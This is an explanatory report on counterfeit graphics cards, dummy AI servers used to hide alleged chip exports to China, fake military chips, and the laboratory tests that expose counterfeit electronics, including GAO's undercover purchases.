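The capacitors around the die, which steady the processor's power supply, are harder to disguise than the marking. They sit on fixed metal pads on the substrate, and the GA102 and AD102 substrates have different layouts. A counterfeiter can sand a GA102 die and engrave "AD102" on it, but moving the capacitors would mean making a new substrate. A buyer can compare their pattern with a photograph of a genuine AD102. Club386's *This fake Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090 looks scarily convincing* found that the small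 parts around the edge were really the only visible difference.

That layout helped to expose the March 2025 card from Palit, which had cost 3,800 yuan. TechSpot reports that the outside showed no sign of damage or alteration. heise online's *Counterfeit GeForce graphics cards* suggests this may be because the forgers used original coolers and boards left over from the AI conversions. In that case they would not have had to forge the stickers or even the box.

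In June 2025 a customer in China sent a repairer four faulty RTX 4090s that had cost 10,000 yuan each. Three were fakes. Tom's Hardware's *Customer sends four RTX 4090s to a repair technician* reports that the position of the QR code on the substrate exposed two of the cards. The code is in the very bottom-left corner on a genuine AD102 and slightly higher on the older chips.

Unlike the other two, the third chip had its capacitors and QR code in the right places, according to a hardware account on X quoted in Thubron's *Repair technician finds three of four RTX 4090s were fakes*. However, the substrate was the wrong shade of green and its metal frame was loose. Both articles call all three chips older processors, but an ordinary GA102 would not have the AD102's layout, so the third may have been an early imitation.

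Problems with the memory are often easier to detect than problems with the processor. On the 2024 Asus card, Northwest Repair found at least one memory chip that held 256 MB instead of 2 GB, according to TechSpot. The resistance across the processor was also so high that the processor seemed to be missing.

Northwest Repair's April 2026 card was made much more carefully. The part numbers and logos were right, and the compound that seals the processor's edges was in place, though a little dark. According to TechRadar's *Fake GPUs have gotten so good*, the repairer at first attributed the dark colour to heavy use. Under a microscope, one solder pad looked different from those around it, and the tops of the memory chips had clearly been sanded. The repairer then compared the processor with a GA102 from an RTX 3090, and the two matched.

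Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 sent for repair is a sophisticated fake* reports the repairer's view that only a factory could have made the fake. That seems too strong, because the card did not work, and attaching chips neatly is easier than making them run. The workshops that convert RTX 4090s for AI have the soldering equipment, the skill and a supply of empty boards, so one of them is a plausible source. However, the card has been traced only to an eBay seller, who said it came from a pallet of Amazon returns. heise online doubts that story, because professional dealers usually pick out valuable items before selling such pallets.

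### Plastic and metal imitations

The June 2026 fake had a piece of plastic in place of a processor. Brother Zhang, a well-known hardware dealer in China, bought the card as broken for 1,500 yuan. The plastic carried the correct model number, AD102-300-A1, but above that was the code "TW 3043E2". If the first two digits stand for the year and the next two for the week, as on many chips, the code gives a manufacturing date of October 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* reports that the fake die also had no QR code and felt unusually smooth.

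TweakTown's *Repair channel buys ASUS RTX 4090 for $222 and finds plastic die* says the card looked real until the thermal paste came off. This grey paste carries heat from the die to the cooler and also hides the marking. TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* adds that the font was wrong, some capacitors were out of place and the forger had glued parts on to fill the space. The memory was not real GDDR6X either, and Tom's Hardware describes the chips as scrap used only to fill the board.

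One of Veklich's customers bought the October 2026 fake, a board without a cooler, for 30,000 rubles as a repair project. Dexter (2026), in *«Самая качественная подделка в истории»*, reports that the "processor" was a metal blank on a board from an RTX 3090 Ti. The fake was good enough that the repairers wondered for a while whether they had a genuine engineering sample. Veklich said he could not tell the fake memory chips from the originals.

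HardverFokusz.hu's *Hamis GeForce RTX 4090 kártyát lepleztek le* (2026) reports that the substrate had the wrong color and surface, but that the soldering was professional. It says the memory was GDDR6, which is slower than GDDR6X, while Dexter describes the chips as dummies. Either way, the board had none of the parts a repairer would want from a broken RTX 4090.

Both imitations were sold as broken, so they only had to look right. The buyer could hardly have tested the October board anyway because it had no cooler, as Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* points out. The low price also raised less suspicion than it would have for a working card.

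If the forger paid $50 for an empty board and sold it for $350, that left $300 to cover the imitation chips, the soldering and the profit. Cards sold openly as empty shells can also be fake. PlayGround.ru's *Купил RTX 3090 за $50, а внутри оказался распиленный Radeon R9 280* describes an enthusiast who paid $50 for an RTX 3090 after the seller warned that its processor and memory were probably missing. The buyer found a sawn-up Radeon R9 280 inside, a card from Nvidia's main competitor, AMD.

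Forgers have altered other models in similar ways. Tom's Hardware reports that a supposed RTX 4080 contained a laptop version of the much weaker RTX 3060 with an obviously false AD103 marking.

### Data-center processors

Processors made for AI data centers seem a more profitable target. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that the price of servers with the five-year-old A100 tripled in China, to as much as $82,000. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that by November 2026, sellers there were asking up to $3.4 million for a server with Nvidia's B300, five to six times the US price.

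Yet there seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a buyer who paid for such a processor and received a swapped or imitation one. The closest is *GPU authenticity*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum in which the owner of some H100 cards asked whether they were counterfeit or refurbished, partly because a "warranty void if removed" sticker covered one of the screws. The cards otherwise looked fine, and nobody in the thread established that anything was wrong with them.

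The lack of cases may mean such fakes are rare, since someone spending a million dollars on a server can insist on seeing it run. But fakes may also go unreported, because buyers of smuggled hardware have good reason not to complain in public, and servers rarely end up with the repairers who exposed the RTX 4090 fakes.

A reply in the forum thread said that the H100 supports attestation, a secret-key check of the kind described earlier. This is a stronger check than any available for an RTX 4090. The owner needs a compatible Intel or AMD processor, and must switch both it and the H100 into a special security mode before running Nvidia's verification software. Attestation identifies the chip, but would not by itself show whether the card was new.

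Used graphics card parts circulate. Independent repair shops in China salvage chips from dead boards that carried banned processors, according to Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025).

### What a buyer can check

The best check for a card sold as working is to run it before paying. All the fake RTX 4090s in the table would have failed, because none could produce a picture. The test suits a buyer who wants a working card, but it can't distinguish a fake from a genuine card with a fault. In the June 2025 group, it would have rejected all four cards, including the genuine one, which worked again after the repairer replaced two memory chips and some capacitors.

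Producing a picture does not prove that a card is genuine, since a cheaper card may also produce one. A Tom's Hardware reader described buying an RTX 4080 Super from Amazon that turned out to be an RTX 4070 Ti, although the serial numbers on the card and box matched. The driver or GPU-Z may identify such a swap, but altered firmware can misreport the model. When heise online looked into the 2025 fakes, it was not known whether any working ones existed or could pass as genuine in GPU-Z.

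A benchmark is harder to fake, because false firmware cannot make an old chip run as fast as a new one. Buyers should run the benchmark themselves and compare the score with published results for the same model. A low score can also come from overheating or a fault, so it is a reason to refuse the card but not proof of fraud. McLoughlin suggests asking the seller for recent benchmarks or a video of the card running. These are much weaker evidence, since they may show a different card, or the same card before someone stripped it.

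Working lights and fans are very weak evidence that a card is genuine. Zuhair explains that a seller can make a card seem to be on by putting a cooler on a matching bare board and plugging in its wires. Fans that didn't spin were a warning sign in Hong Kong, but many genuine cards also stop their fans when they are cool.

Photographs of the outside of a card are no better, because the outside is often genuine. Clear photographs of the bare processor are more useful. They could have shown the 2030 date code, and perhaps the capacitors on the March 2025 card, but probably not the sanded memory that Northwest Repair found with a microscope.

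The serial number on the casing doesn't show whether the parts inside are original. If a forger has stripped a genuine card, its number will still match the box and the receipt, and the manufacturer will recognize it. A mismatch is more informative. In one of the German cases, the numbers on the card and the box differed, and in the other, someone had deliberately made the card's number unreadable, but the buyers noticed only after they had paid.

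A buyer can spot a missing processor by removing the cooler. To catch a swapped one, the buyer also has to clean off the thermal paste and compare the QR code, capacitors and substrate with photographs of a genuine AD102, and few private sellers will allow this.

It is still the main option for a card sold as broken, which cannot be run. Electrical measurements can help but are hard to interpret. Northwest Repair measured an unusually high resistance on its 2024 fake and many short circuits on the 2026 one. A genuine card with a fault may also have a short circuit. Nobody has published a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for any of these checks.

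## Look-alikes prepared to hide a theft or an export

Unlike the fakes described so far, which were meant to be sold, the fakes in two American criminal cases were meant to sit on a shelf or in a warehouse so that anyone who checked the stock would not notice that the real items were gone. The first case involves military chips in 2015, and the second involves AI servers that, according to prosecutors, went to China in 2024 and 2025.

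A fake of this kind can be much cruder than one made for sale. Most buyers try to use the part and soon complain if it doesn't work. A fake in storage only has to fool whoever checks the inventory, and that person may just count boxes and compare numbers with a list.

### Fake chips for a Navy shelf

The 2015 plot began with a search for genuine chips. Federal agents had been investigating Jiang Yan, a parts dealer in China, since 2012. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Chinese Nationals Arrested* (2015), Yan sold an undercover agent 45 counterfeit Intel processors in October 2014 and March 2015, after the agent said they were for a Navy contract involving submarines.

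That summer another dealer, Xianfeng Zuo, asked Yan to find several advanced Xilinx chips with military uses. These chips tolerate radiation, so they can work in space. Yan took the request to the agent and offered $37,000 each for 22 of them, or $814,000 in all.

The agent warned that nobody could legally ship the chips abroad without an export license, and that someone would have to steal them from Navy stock. Yan still wanted them and offered to supply fakes to replace them. When the agent asked whether the fakes would work, Yan said they looked the same but were "not ok for function".

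Eight fakes, each with a counterfeit Xilinx label, were shipped from China in two packages in November 2015. The original complaint named Yan as the shipper, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of China Sentenced to 15 Months in Prison* names a third dealer, Daofu Zhang. In December, all three dealers flew to the United States and drove to Milford, Connecticut, to pay for and collect the genuine chips. Federal agents arrested them there on December 10.

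Yan, Zhang and Zuo had all pleaded guilty by mid-April 2016. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of China Pleads Guilty to Trafficking in Counterfeit Computer Chips* (2016), each admitted conspiring to traffic in counterfeit goods, and Yan also admitted trying to export chips without a license. The complaint had also charged them with receiving stolen government property, but none of the pleas covered that charge. The judge sentenced Zhang and Zuo to 15 months each, and Zuo forfeited $63,000 in cash that agents had seized at the arrest. Yan had not yet been sentenced when the department announced Zuo's sentence.

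The department gave no price for the fakes, but their cost would hardly have affected the deal. Even at $100 each, 22 fakes would have cost $2,200, about 0.3% of what Yan was offering for the real chips. Only eight fakes arrived, so if the agent had really taken 22 chips, 14 of them would have had no fake to replace them.

The theft was only the agent's cover story, so no Navy storekeeper ever checked the fakes. They were discovered because the dealers' supposed accomplice was an investigator. The case shows that a dealer could obtain look-alikes within about four months, but it does not show that they would have passed a real inventory check.

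The look-alikes probably would have passed as genuine, at least for a while, because a storekeeper who counted them or read their labels would have had no reason to object. The first serious test would have come when someone took a chip from stock, perhaps years later, and put it on a circuit board. A chip that doesn't work at all would most likely fail then, before it got into a submarine or satellite. In that respect it is less dangerous than the counterfeit memory chips in the C-27J's displays, most of which worked when L-3 installed them.

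Even then, the Navy might have blamed a fake in stock on a dishonest broker rather than a thief, because military suppliers had unknowingly bought many counterfeits.

### Dummy servers for an audit

Super Micro Computer is a California company that builds AI servers, many with Nvidia processors. Sending a server with Nvidia's H100, H200 or B200 to China requires a US license. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three people linked to the company: its co-founder and board member Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang of its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Super Micro is not a defendant.

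The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes an alleged scheme in which Liaw and Chang told executives at a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Super Micro received false documents naming Company-1 as the final user.

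Most accounts of the case cite two sums. Company-1 paid about $2.5 billion for Super Micro's servers in 2024 and 2025, and servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors also refer more loosely to billions of dollars' worth of diverted servers, but they don't specify in their announcement how much of the $2.5 billion was for servers that reached China. The dates for the smaller sum cover about three weeks, although The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* gives six.

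Super Micro's staff became wary as the orders grew. The compliance team, which makes sure the company obeys export rules, put holds on shipments and started audits, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted.

The auditors would expect to see the servers, which were no longer there. Prosecutors allege that the defendants therefore set up thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of Super Micro's machines, where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. The department published photographs of some of the dummies in a rented warehouse, set up for an audit in August 2025, roughly three months after the spring shipments. It did not say how many were used for that audit.

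The dummies may not have faced close inspection. According to NonPro Archive, the indictment alleges that Chang worked with Company-1's executives to control access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. The Next Web adds that a company auditor who should have been on site for a separate inspection was elsewhere, enjoying himself at Company-1's expense. If these allegations are true, much rougher replicas might also have passed.

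Nobody has published what the dummies cost, but it was probably little compared with the price of the real servers. The prices Ferreira reported for servers with the newer B300 imply a US price of around $600,000 each. At that price, Company-1's $2.5 billion of purchases would have bought a little over 4,000 servers. The real number may well be higher, because most of the servers in this case had older chips and were probably cheaper. Four thousand dummies at $1,000 each would have cost $4 million, or 0.16% of those purchases. The $1,000 is a guess, but even at ten times that price the dummies would have cost less than 2% of the total.

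### The Commerce Department's inspection

In December 2025 the US Commerce Department carried out its own post-shipment verification, in which an officer visits the foreign buyer to check whether exported goods are at the location given in the paperwork.

Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker prepared for the visit by reusing some of the dummies from August. They took the dummies out of their boxes, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on the boxes and the dummies, and repacked the dummies in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work.

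The relabeling suggests that they expected the officer to check serial numbers against a list, and that this list differed from the one in August, since otherwise the dummies would already have had the right stickers. If both inferences are correct, one set of dummies could stand in for different groups of missing servers, which would make the method even cheaper.

Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters wrote that the defendants took the stickers off the real machines before the machines went to China, but the Justice Department's announcement mentions only the boxes and the dummies. If Reuters is right, the dummies had serial numbers that Super Micro had issued, and looking them up would have confirmed them.

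The U.S. Department of Justice says the defendants staged the dummies "in an attempt to pass" the inspection. Its second announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, describes the purpose as misleading inspectors. Neither passage states whether the officer believed the dummies were genuine, so it is unclear whether the attempt succeeded.

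Other accounts go further. Gerut (2026) wrote in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* that, according to the Justice Department, dummies were used "to fool" a Commerce Department audit. Super Micro's chief executive, Liang (2026), stated in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* that the scheme had deceived both federal authorities and the company's compliance team. Liang's admission about the company's team is fairly credible because it is embarrassing. But he was also presenting Super Micro as a victim, and its failure looks more excusable if the government was deceived too.

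The Next Web reports that the inspector did not see the real servers because they were already in China, which would be true whether or not the dummies were convincing. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the indictment accuses Sun of lying to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection, but this does not show that the officer was deceived.

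The timing is weak evidence that the deception did not work for long. Prosecutors filed the indictment on March 17, 2026, about three months after the inspection. A case involving billions of dollars and several countries would normally take longer to prepare, so investigators may already have suspected Company-1 when the officer arrived. The department's announcement does not explain what first made them suspicious.

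### The case by December 2026

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four conspiracy counts. Three were announced in March: conspiring to break export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. The fourth is conspiring to obstruct justice. Sentencing is due in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The trial was due in November 2026, but the court postponed it to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had demanded documents from Super Micro (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Chang had not appeared in court by October. News reports of Sun's plea still attribute the account of the dummy servers to the indictment, so the details remain allegations that no court has tested against Liaw or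 Chang.

In August, Super Micro announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, notes that the company released very few details, though it said it had dismissed or otherwise disciplined several employees in sales, technical support and business development. In July, authorities in Taiwan detained four Super Micro employees for questioning in a parallel investigation.

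It is less clear whether inspections have improved. Liang promised more rigorous oversight of exports. The Next Web reports that the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls received 23% more money for fiscal year 2026, some of it for enforcing the chip rules. That could pay for more visits, but look-alikes could still fool an officer who only reads the stickers. Neither Super Micro nor the bureau appears to have announced that its inspectors will now open servers or switch them on.

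Changes in the export rules may also reduce the demand for dummies, because buyers who can get chips legally have less need to hide an export. In December 2025 the White House announced that it would allow sales of certain chips to approved customers in China, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review license applications for some older AI hardware case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. But the high prices of B300 servers in China suggest that smuggling the newest models could still be very profitable.

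### Which checks the look-alikes could pass

An even simpler substitute, which needs no replica, is a sealed box with the right label and a filling of about the right weight. The table compares such a box with the fakes from the two cases. The sources directly support only the fact that neither the fake chips nor the dummy servers worked. The rest is inferred from their descriptions of the fakes.

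| Check | Sealed box of other goods | Fake Xilinx chip | Dummy server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the boxes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Read labels and stickers | Passes if the label is right | Probably passes | Passes if the numbers match the list |
| Open the box and look | Fails | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Open the server's case or the chip's package | Nothing to open | Depends on the die | Probably fails |
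| Switch it on | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Read the device identifier | Fails | Probably fails | Fails |
| Measure performance | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Counting boxes can reveal a theft only if the thief doesn't replace everything taken. A count would have revealed the loss of the 14 chips for which Yan's group had sent no fake, but not the loss of the other eight. Weighing the boxes would be a slightly better check, because an empty metal case is much lighter than a full server, but a forger can add ballast to make up the difference.

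Reading stickers takes longer and exposes only a careless substitution. If the stickers on the dummies came from real servers, every number would have been correct even though all the servers were missing. An honest warehouse can also fail this check if a worker has put a server back in the wrong box.

Opening the case is probably the cheapest check that would have caught the dummies. An inspector can usually lift a server's lid without damaging anything and compare the inside with a photograph of the same model. But a laboratory has to destroy a chip to look inside it, and a Navy storekeeper would not readily sacrifice a $37,000 part. The result might also be unclear, since a forger could have started with a dead or cheaper Xilinx chip whose die has the right maker's name.

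A better dummy could pass a brief look under the lid. The processors in a server sit under large metal heat sinks, so a forger could install the heat sinks and leave out the processors. Coolers also hid the fraud in the fake RTX 4090s. To detect this, an inspector would have to remove at least one heat sink, which takes more time and skill, and the owner of a genuine server might reasonably object.

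Switching the servers on would have exposed every dummy in this case. Transport can damage a genuine server, so one that fails to start proves little, but ten failures in a row would be very hard to explain. AI servers need a great deal of electricity and cooling, and a storage warehouse may have neither, so an inspector could have a few machines taken to a data center. If every server is a dummy, testing one is enough, as long as the inspector chooses it. In the C-27J case, the sellers chose the 18 sample chips, and all of them were genuine.

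The last three checks in the table give the same result for these fakes, but they would give different results for better ones. A forger could put an old working computer in a Super Micro case, and it would switch on. With altered firmware, it might also report the model and serial numbers on the inspector's list, much as the graphics cards and Cisco switches did. A performance test would still catch it. The H100's secret-key check should too, if the inspector runs the verification software on a separate computer, because software on the suspect machine could itself be fake.

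A more convincing dummy also costs the forger more. One that only has to look right may be little more than a metal case, but one that switches on needs working parts. One that performs like the original needs processors about as valuable as those that left for China, so the substitution no longer makes sense.

AI servers lose value quickly as newer ones appear, so it is odd for a company to spend billions of dollars on them and leave them in boxes. Without touching the servers, an inspector can ask where they will run and visit that site. The defendants may have expected this question. Prosecutors allege that they helped produce false lease agreements to make it seem that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

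All these checks show only what was there on the day of the visit. The Next Web cites a Tom's Hardware report that accused DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, of setting up "ghost" data centers in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then sending the processors elsewhere. If so, the auditors could have measured the performance of real servers and found nothing wrong. A later surprise visit might have revealed the move. Checking the servers' identity over the internet would cost less, but a genuine server can pass that check from China too.

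## Inspecting the package and the die

The most useful public evidence on physical inspection comes from a small undercover operation that GAO ran between August 2011 and February 2012. GAO invented a company, complete with an owner, employees and a website, and used it to join two online platforms where vendors sell military-grade parts. It bought 16 parts and hired SMT Corporation, Sharpe's company, to test 12 of them. SMT judged all 12 suspect counterfeit.

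For those 12 purchases, GAO used four genuine part numbers from the Senate committee. They belonged to an amplifier, a voltage regulator, a memory chip and a multiplexer (a chip that switches between several signals). The military had used the multiplexer in at least 63 weapon systems and the memory chip in at least 41. Seven of the orders were simply for rare or obsolete parts. In the other five, GAO asked for a date code later than the maker's last production date, so no genuine part could have filled the order. The other four of the 16 purchases used part numbers that do not exist, and GAO did not send those parts to the laboratory.

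GAO asked for new parts in their original packaging, all with the same date code. It got replies from 396 vendors, 334 of them in China, and chose among those with the lowest prices. All 16 parts came from China, from 13 vendors.

Each purchase contained several chips, so the table describes batches. "Fail" means SMT found something wrong with at least some of the chips in the batch, and a dash means the test did not suit the part. A † marks the five purchases with an impossible date.

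| Purchase | Visual inspection | Solvent wipe | Hot Dynasolve | Metal in the pins | X-ray image | Electron microscope | Die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifier 1 | Fail | – | – | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Amplifier 2 | Fail | – | – | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Amplifier 3 † | Fail | – | – | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Multiplexer 1 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
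| Multiplexer 2 † | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Regulator 1 | Fail | – | – | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Regulator 2 | Fail | – | – | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Regulator 3 † | Fail | – | – | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Memory 1 | Fail | Pass | – | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Memory 2 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Memory 3 † | Fail | Fail | – | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
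| Memory 4 † | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| **Failed** | **12 of 12** | **4 of 6** | **3 of 4** | **6 of 12** | **3 of 12** | **10 of 12** | **9 of 12** |

SMT also measured the packages and checked whether the pins took solder properly. Memory 2 had the wrong dimensions and Multiplexer 2 soldered badly. Every other purchase passed both tests.

### Visual inspection

An inspector examines the package and pins under a magnifying lamp or low-power microscope and records the markings and shipping details. This does not damage the chip, so a laboratory can usually inspect the whole batch.

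Visual inspection found suspicious features in all 12 purchases. On several, the top of the package was a different color from the bottom, which suggests that someone had resurfaced it. Other batches had scuffs, reconditioned pins or unknown residues. In one batch of memory chips, the manufacturer's logo was misshapen and lacked detail. In another, some chips had faded markings and others had none. All three batches of regulators contained chips with seals of different colors. According to SMT, this is common when a forger gives chips from many batches the same date and lot code.

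Some of these signs appear only when an inspector compares chips within a batch. A buyer with a single regulator could not have noticed that the seals varied.

Visual inspection can miss the powder-blasted packages and newly made clones described earlier. It can also make genuine chips look fake, because makers change their packages. Carta, Urru and colleagues (2025), in *Electronics authentication using electrical measurements and machine learning*, studied a small power amplifier that ran short during the COVID-19 pandemic and was then heavily counterfeited. Its maker had changed both the plastic and the metal frame over the years, so two genuine chips could look different outside and under X-rays. Carta and colleagues therefore considered external inspection and X-ray analysis unreliable for this part. An inspector who compared new stock with one old reference part might well have rejected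 genuine chips.

### Solvents

In the ordinary solvent test, SMT used a mixture of mineral spirits and isopropyl alcohol to check whether the marking resisted wiping, and pure acetone to remove ordinary blacktopping. If a coating resisted acetone, the laboratory could use hot Dynasolve, a stronger solvent.

The wipe exposed four of the six purchases SMT tried it on. It removed the false surface from both batches of multiplexers and the marking from two batches of memory chips. Dynasolve gave the clearest result of the investigation, revealing the remains of a different manufacturer's name and a different part number on Multiplexer 1. A scratch can have an innocent cause, but another company's name under the marking is hard to explain that way.

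Solvent tests don't work on some parts. SMT did not try them on the amplifiers or regulators. GAO explains that forgers can remark some parts without a coating, and that on others the solvent would remove even a genuine marking. Forgers have also developed resurfacing methods that withstand acetone, and NASA found that Dynasolve can damage genuine packages. A chip that has lost its marking is hard to sell or use, so laboratories normally test only a few from each batch.

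### The metal in the pins

X-ray fluorescence identifies the chemical elements in a small area of a sample. X-rays from the instrument knock electrons out of the metal's atoms. Other electrons drop into the gaps and give off X-rays whose energies differ for each element. The test is quick and does not damage the chip.

Military specifications required the coating on the pins to contain at least 3% lead. SMT found no lead in the pins of the amplifiers and regulators, so all six of those purchases failed. On the first two batches of regulators, the metal at the top of a pin also differed from the metal at the bottom. SMT concluded that someone had lengthened the pins to deceive buyers, presumably because the original pins had been cut short when the chips were removed from their old boards.

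The presence of lead in the pin coating can be suspicious too. Guin and colleagues report measurements of a chip pulled from a circuit board. Its pins had a thicker coating than those of known good samples, and the coating contained some lead. An inspector therefore needs a reference part or the maker's specification to know what the coating should be.

The test reveals little about the chip itself. SMT's result showed that the parts were not the military-grade ones GAO had ordered, but it could not show who had made them, because many legitimate commercial chips also have lead-free pins. The multiplexers and memory chips all passed, although other tests showed that forgers had resurfaced them.

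Infrared spectroscopy does a similar job for plastics and coatings. Each material absorbs its own pattern of infrared wavelengths, which an inspector can compare with the pattern from a reference part. Guin and colleagues recommend it for finding residue from powder blasting or from the chemicals recyclers use to clean chips.

### X-ray images

An X-ray image shows the die, the metal frame and the connecting wires as shadows inside the closed package. It can reveal a missing die, a die of the wrong size or broken wires. SMT usually X-rays every chip in a batch.

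Only three of the 12 purchases failed the X-ray test, each because chips from the same batch contained different dies. SMT found problems in six other purchases only after opening the packages. The dies in those batches probably looked alike in outline, and an ordinary X-ray image does not show the tiny letters and revision numbers on the silicon.

A scanner can combine many X-ray images, taken from different angles, into a three-dimensional model. Chakraborty and Forte show a chip with broken wires that are visible only in such a model. They also report experiments in which the radiation from scans of about two hours noticeably changed the time that older types of flash memory needed to erase data. Programmable chips with smaller, more modern circuits were almost unaffected. A quick flat image needs much less radiation than a long scan, but a laboratory that plans to return old memory chips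 to stock should still keep the dose low.

Terahertz radiation, which has a lower frequency than infrared light, can also pass through plastic. Metal blocks it, and silicon absorbs part of it. Chakraborty and Forte show two Intel flash chips with the same lot marking but different frames and differently oriented dies. Both X-ray and terahertz images reveal these differences.

### Electron microscopes

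A scanning electron microscope moves a narrow beam of electrons over the surface and builds an image from the electrons that come back. It shows much finer detail than an optical microscope. Inspectors looking for counterfeits use it mainly to find traces of sanding, blasting or lapping (grinding away a thin, even layer of the package).

Ten of the 12 purchases failed, including all six batches of multiplexers and memory chips. Two of the memory batches had passed the ordinary acetone wipe, but microscopy showed that they had been resurfaced.

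The two batches that passed were regulators. Their seals varied in color, their pins contained no lead and the revision numbers on their dies did not match. SMT usually puts only two chips from a batch under the electron microscope, so the ones it examined may have had no obvious marks while others did. Another possibility is that the forger changed the markings without grinding the surface.

Inspectors examine so few parts mainly because of the time it takes. According to Guin and colleagues, a detailed inspection of a single part can take several hours. The inspection leaves a closed package intact, but looking at the die this way requires opening the chip first.

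### Acoustic microscopes

An acoustic microscope sends ultrasound into a chip submerged in purified water or alcohol and records how much of the sound each layer reflects or lets through. Air affects sound very differently from plastic or silicon, so a thin gap inside the package shows up clearly. The image can show cracks, air pockets, or places where the plastic has come away from the die. Heat from removing a chip from a circuit board may cause such damage, but poor storage could also cause it in a genuine chip.

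The same instrument can reveal sanding marks and traces of old lettering when set to record reflections from the surface. Guin and colleagues describe the method as non-destructive. Higher frequencies give a sharper image but do not reach as deep, so one scan may not show everything. SMT's list of tests for GAO does not include acoustic microscopy, so the undercover purchases give no evidence of how well it works.

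### Opening the package

A laboratory exposes the die by dissolving a plastic package with acid or cutting the lid off a ceramic or metal one. An inspector can then read the markings on the silicon and compare the circuit's layout with that of a genuine part. This examination is the most informative physical test, but it leaves the chip unusable.

The two Memory 1 chips that SMT opened contained dies from a competitor of the manufacturer named on the package, with a different part number. The dies had copyright dates of 1986 and 1992. In Multiplexer 2, SMT found two types of die, one of which did not match the part number.

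In the amplifiers and regulators that failed, the dies had inconsistent markings or came from different revisions of the design. SMT considered the dies in Amplifier 3 correct for that part, but still failed the batch because they varied. The regulator's manufacturer told SMT that it was "very unusual to have two die runs in a common assembly lot". Such variation is good evidence of mixing, but a genuine batch that spans a design change could fail for the same reason.

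Three of the four batches of memory chips passed the die test. In Memory 4, the dies were consistent with the genuine part, but the surface and date code made the chips suspect. A laboratory that checked only the dies would have accepted a quarter of the purchases.

Opening the package works best against copies, because a copied design nearly always differs somewhere from the original. Carta and colleagues used hot nitric acid to open five types of suspect amplifier and compared their layouts under an optical microscope. One was original and four were imitations, although some had a logo similar to the real manufacturer's. They regard this comparison as conclusive, but it requires a good photograph of the original die. They had plenty of genuine parts from an authorized distributor, but a buyer of a chip discontinued in 2001 may have none to compare against.

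### Which combinations worked

Guin and colleagues maintain that no single test can detect every counterfeit. GAO's results support this, even though they cover only a small group of fairly similar fakes. Every test except visual inspection missed some of the purchases SMT tried it on.

Yet two nondestructive tests would together have flagged all 12 batches. X-ray fluorescence caught the six batches of amplifiers and regulators, and the electron microscope caught the six batches of multiplexers and memory chips. Opening the packages showed what the chips really were, which matters more to an investigator than to a buyer, but it wasn't needed to reject any batch.

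The fluorescence and solvent tests also complemented each other. SMT could use solvents only on the multiplexers and memory chips, which were also the only parts whose pins had the right metal. Together, fluorescence, the solvent wipe and Dynasolve exposed 11 of the 12 purchases, missing only Memory 1, the one with a competitor's dies inside.

These combinations may not work as well elsewhere. All the purchases with lead-free pins involved only two part numbers, and another forger could easily use the right plating. Chakraborty and Forte say that the usual physical and electrical tests cover recycled and remarked chips well, but only partly cover copies, defective chips and tampered chips.

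### The manufacturer's records

The simplest check in GAO's investigation needed no equipment. SMT and GAO asked the manufacturers when they had stopped making the parts.

Memory 3 had a date code from 2006 and Memory 4 had one from 2007, but the manufacturer had last shipped that chip in 2003. Regulator 3 had a 2008 date code, although its maker had announced the last chance to order in 2001. The amplifier's last orders were also in 2001, yet the vendor of Amplifier 3 had agreed to supply chips from 2010 or later.

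GAO had asked for impossible dates in all of these cases, so the vendors had to supply false ones or turn down the sale. The other seven purchases, also fakes, are a fairer test because the vendors could have used any date. Two of them, one of amplifiers and one of regulators, still had date codes that the manufacturer said were impossible under its marking system. GAO reports no such contradiction for the other five.

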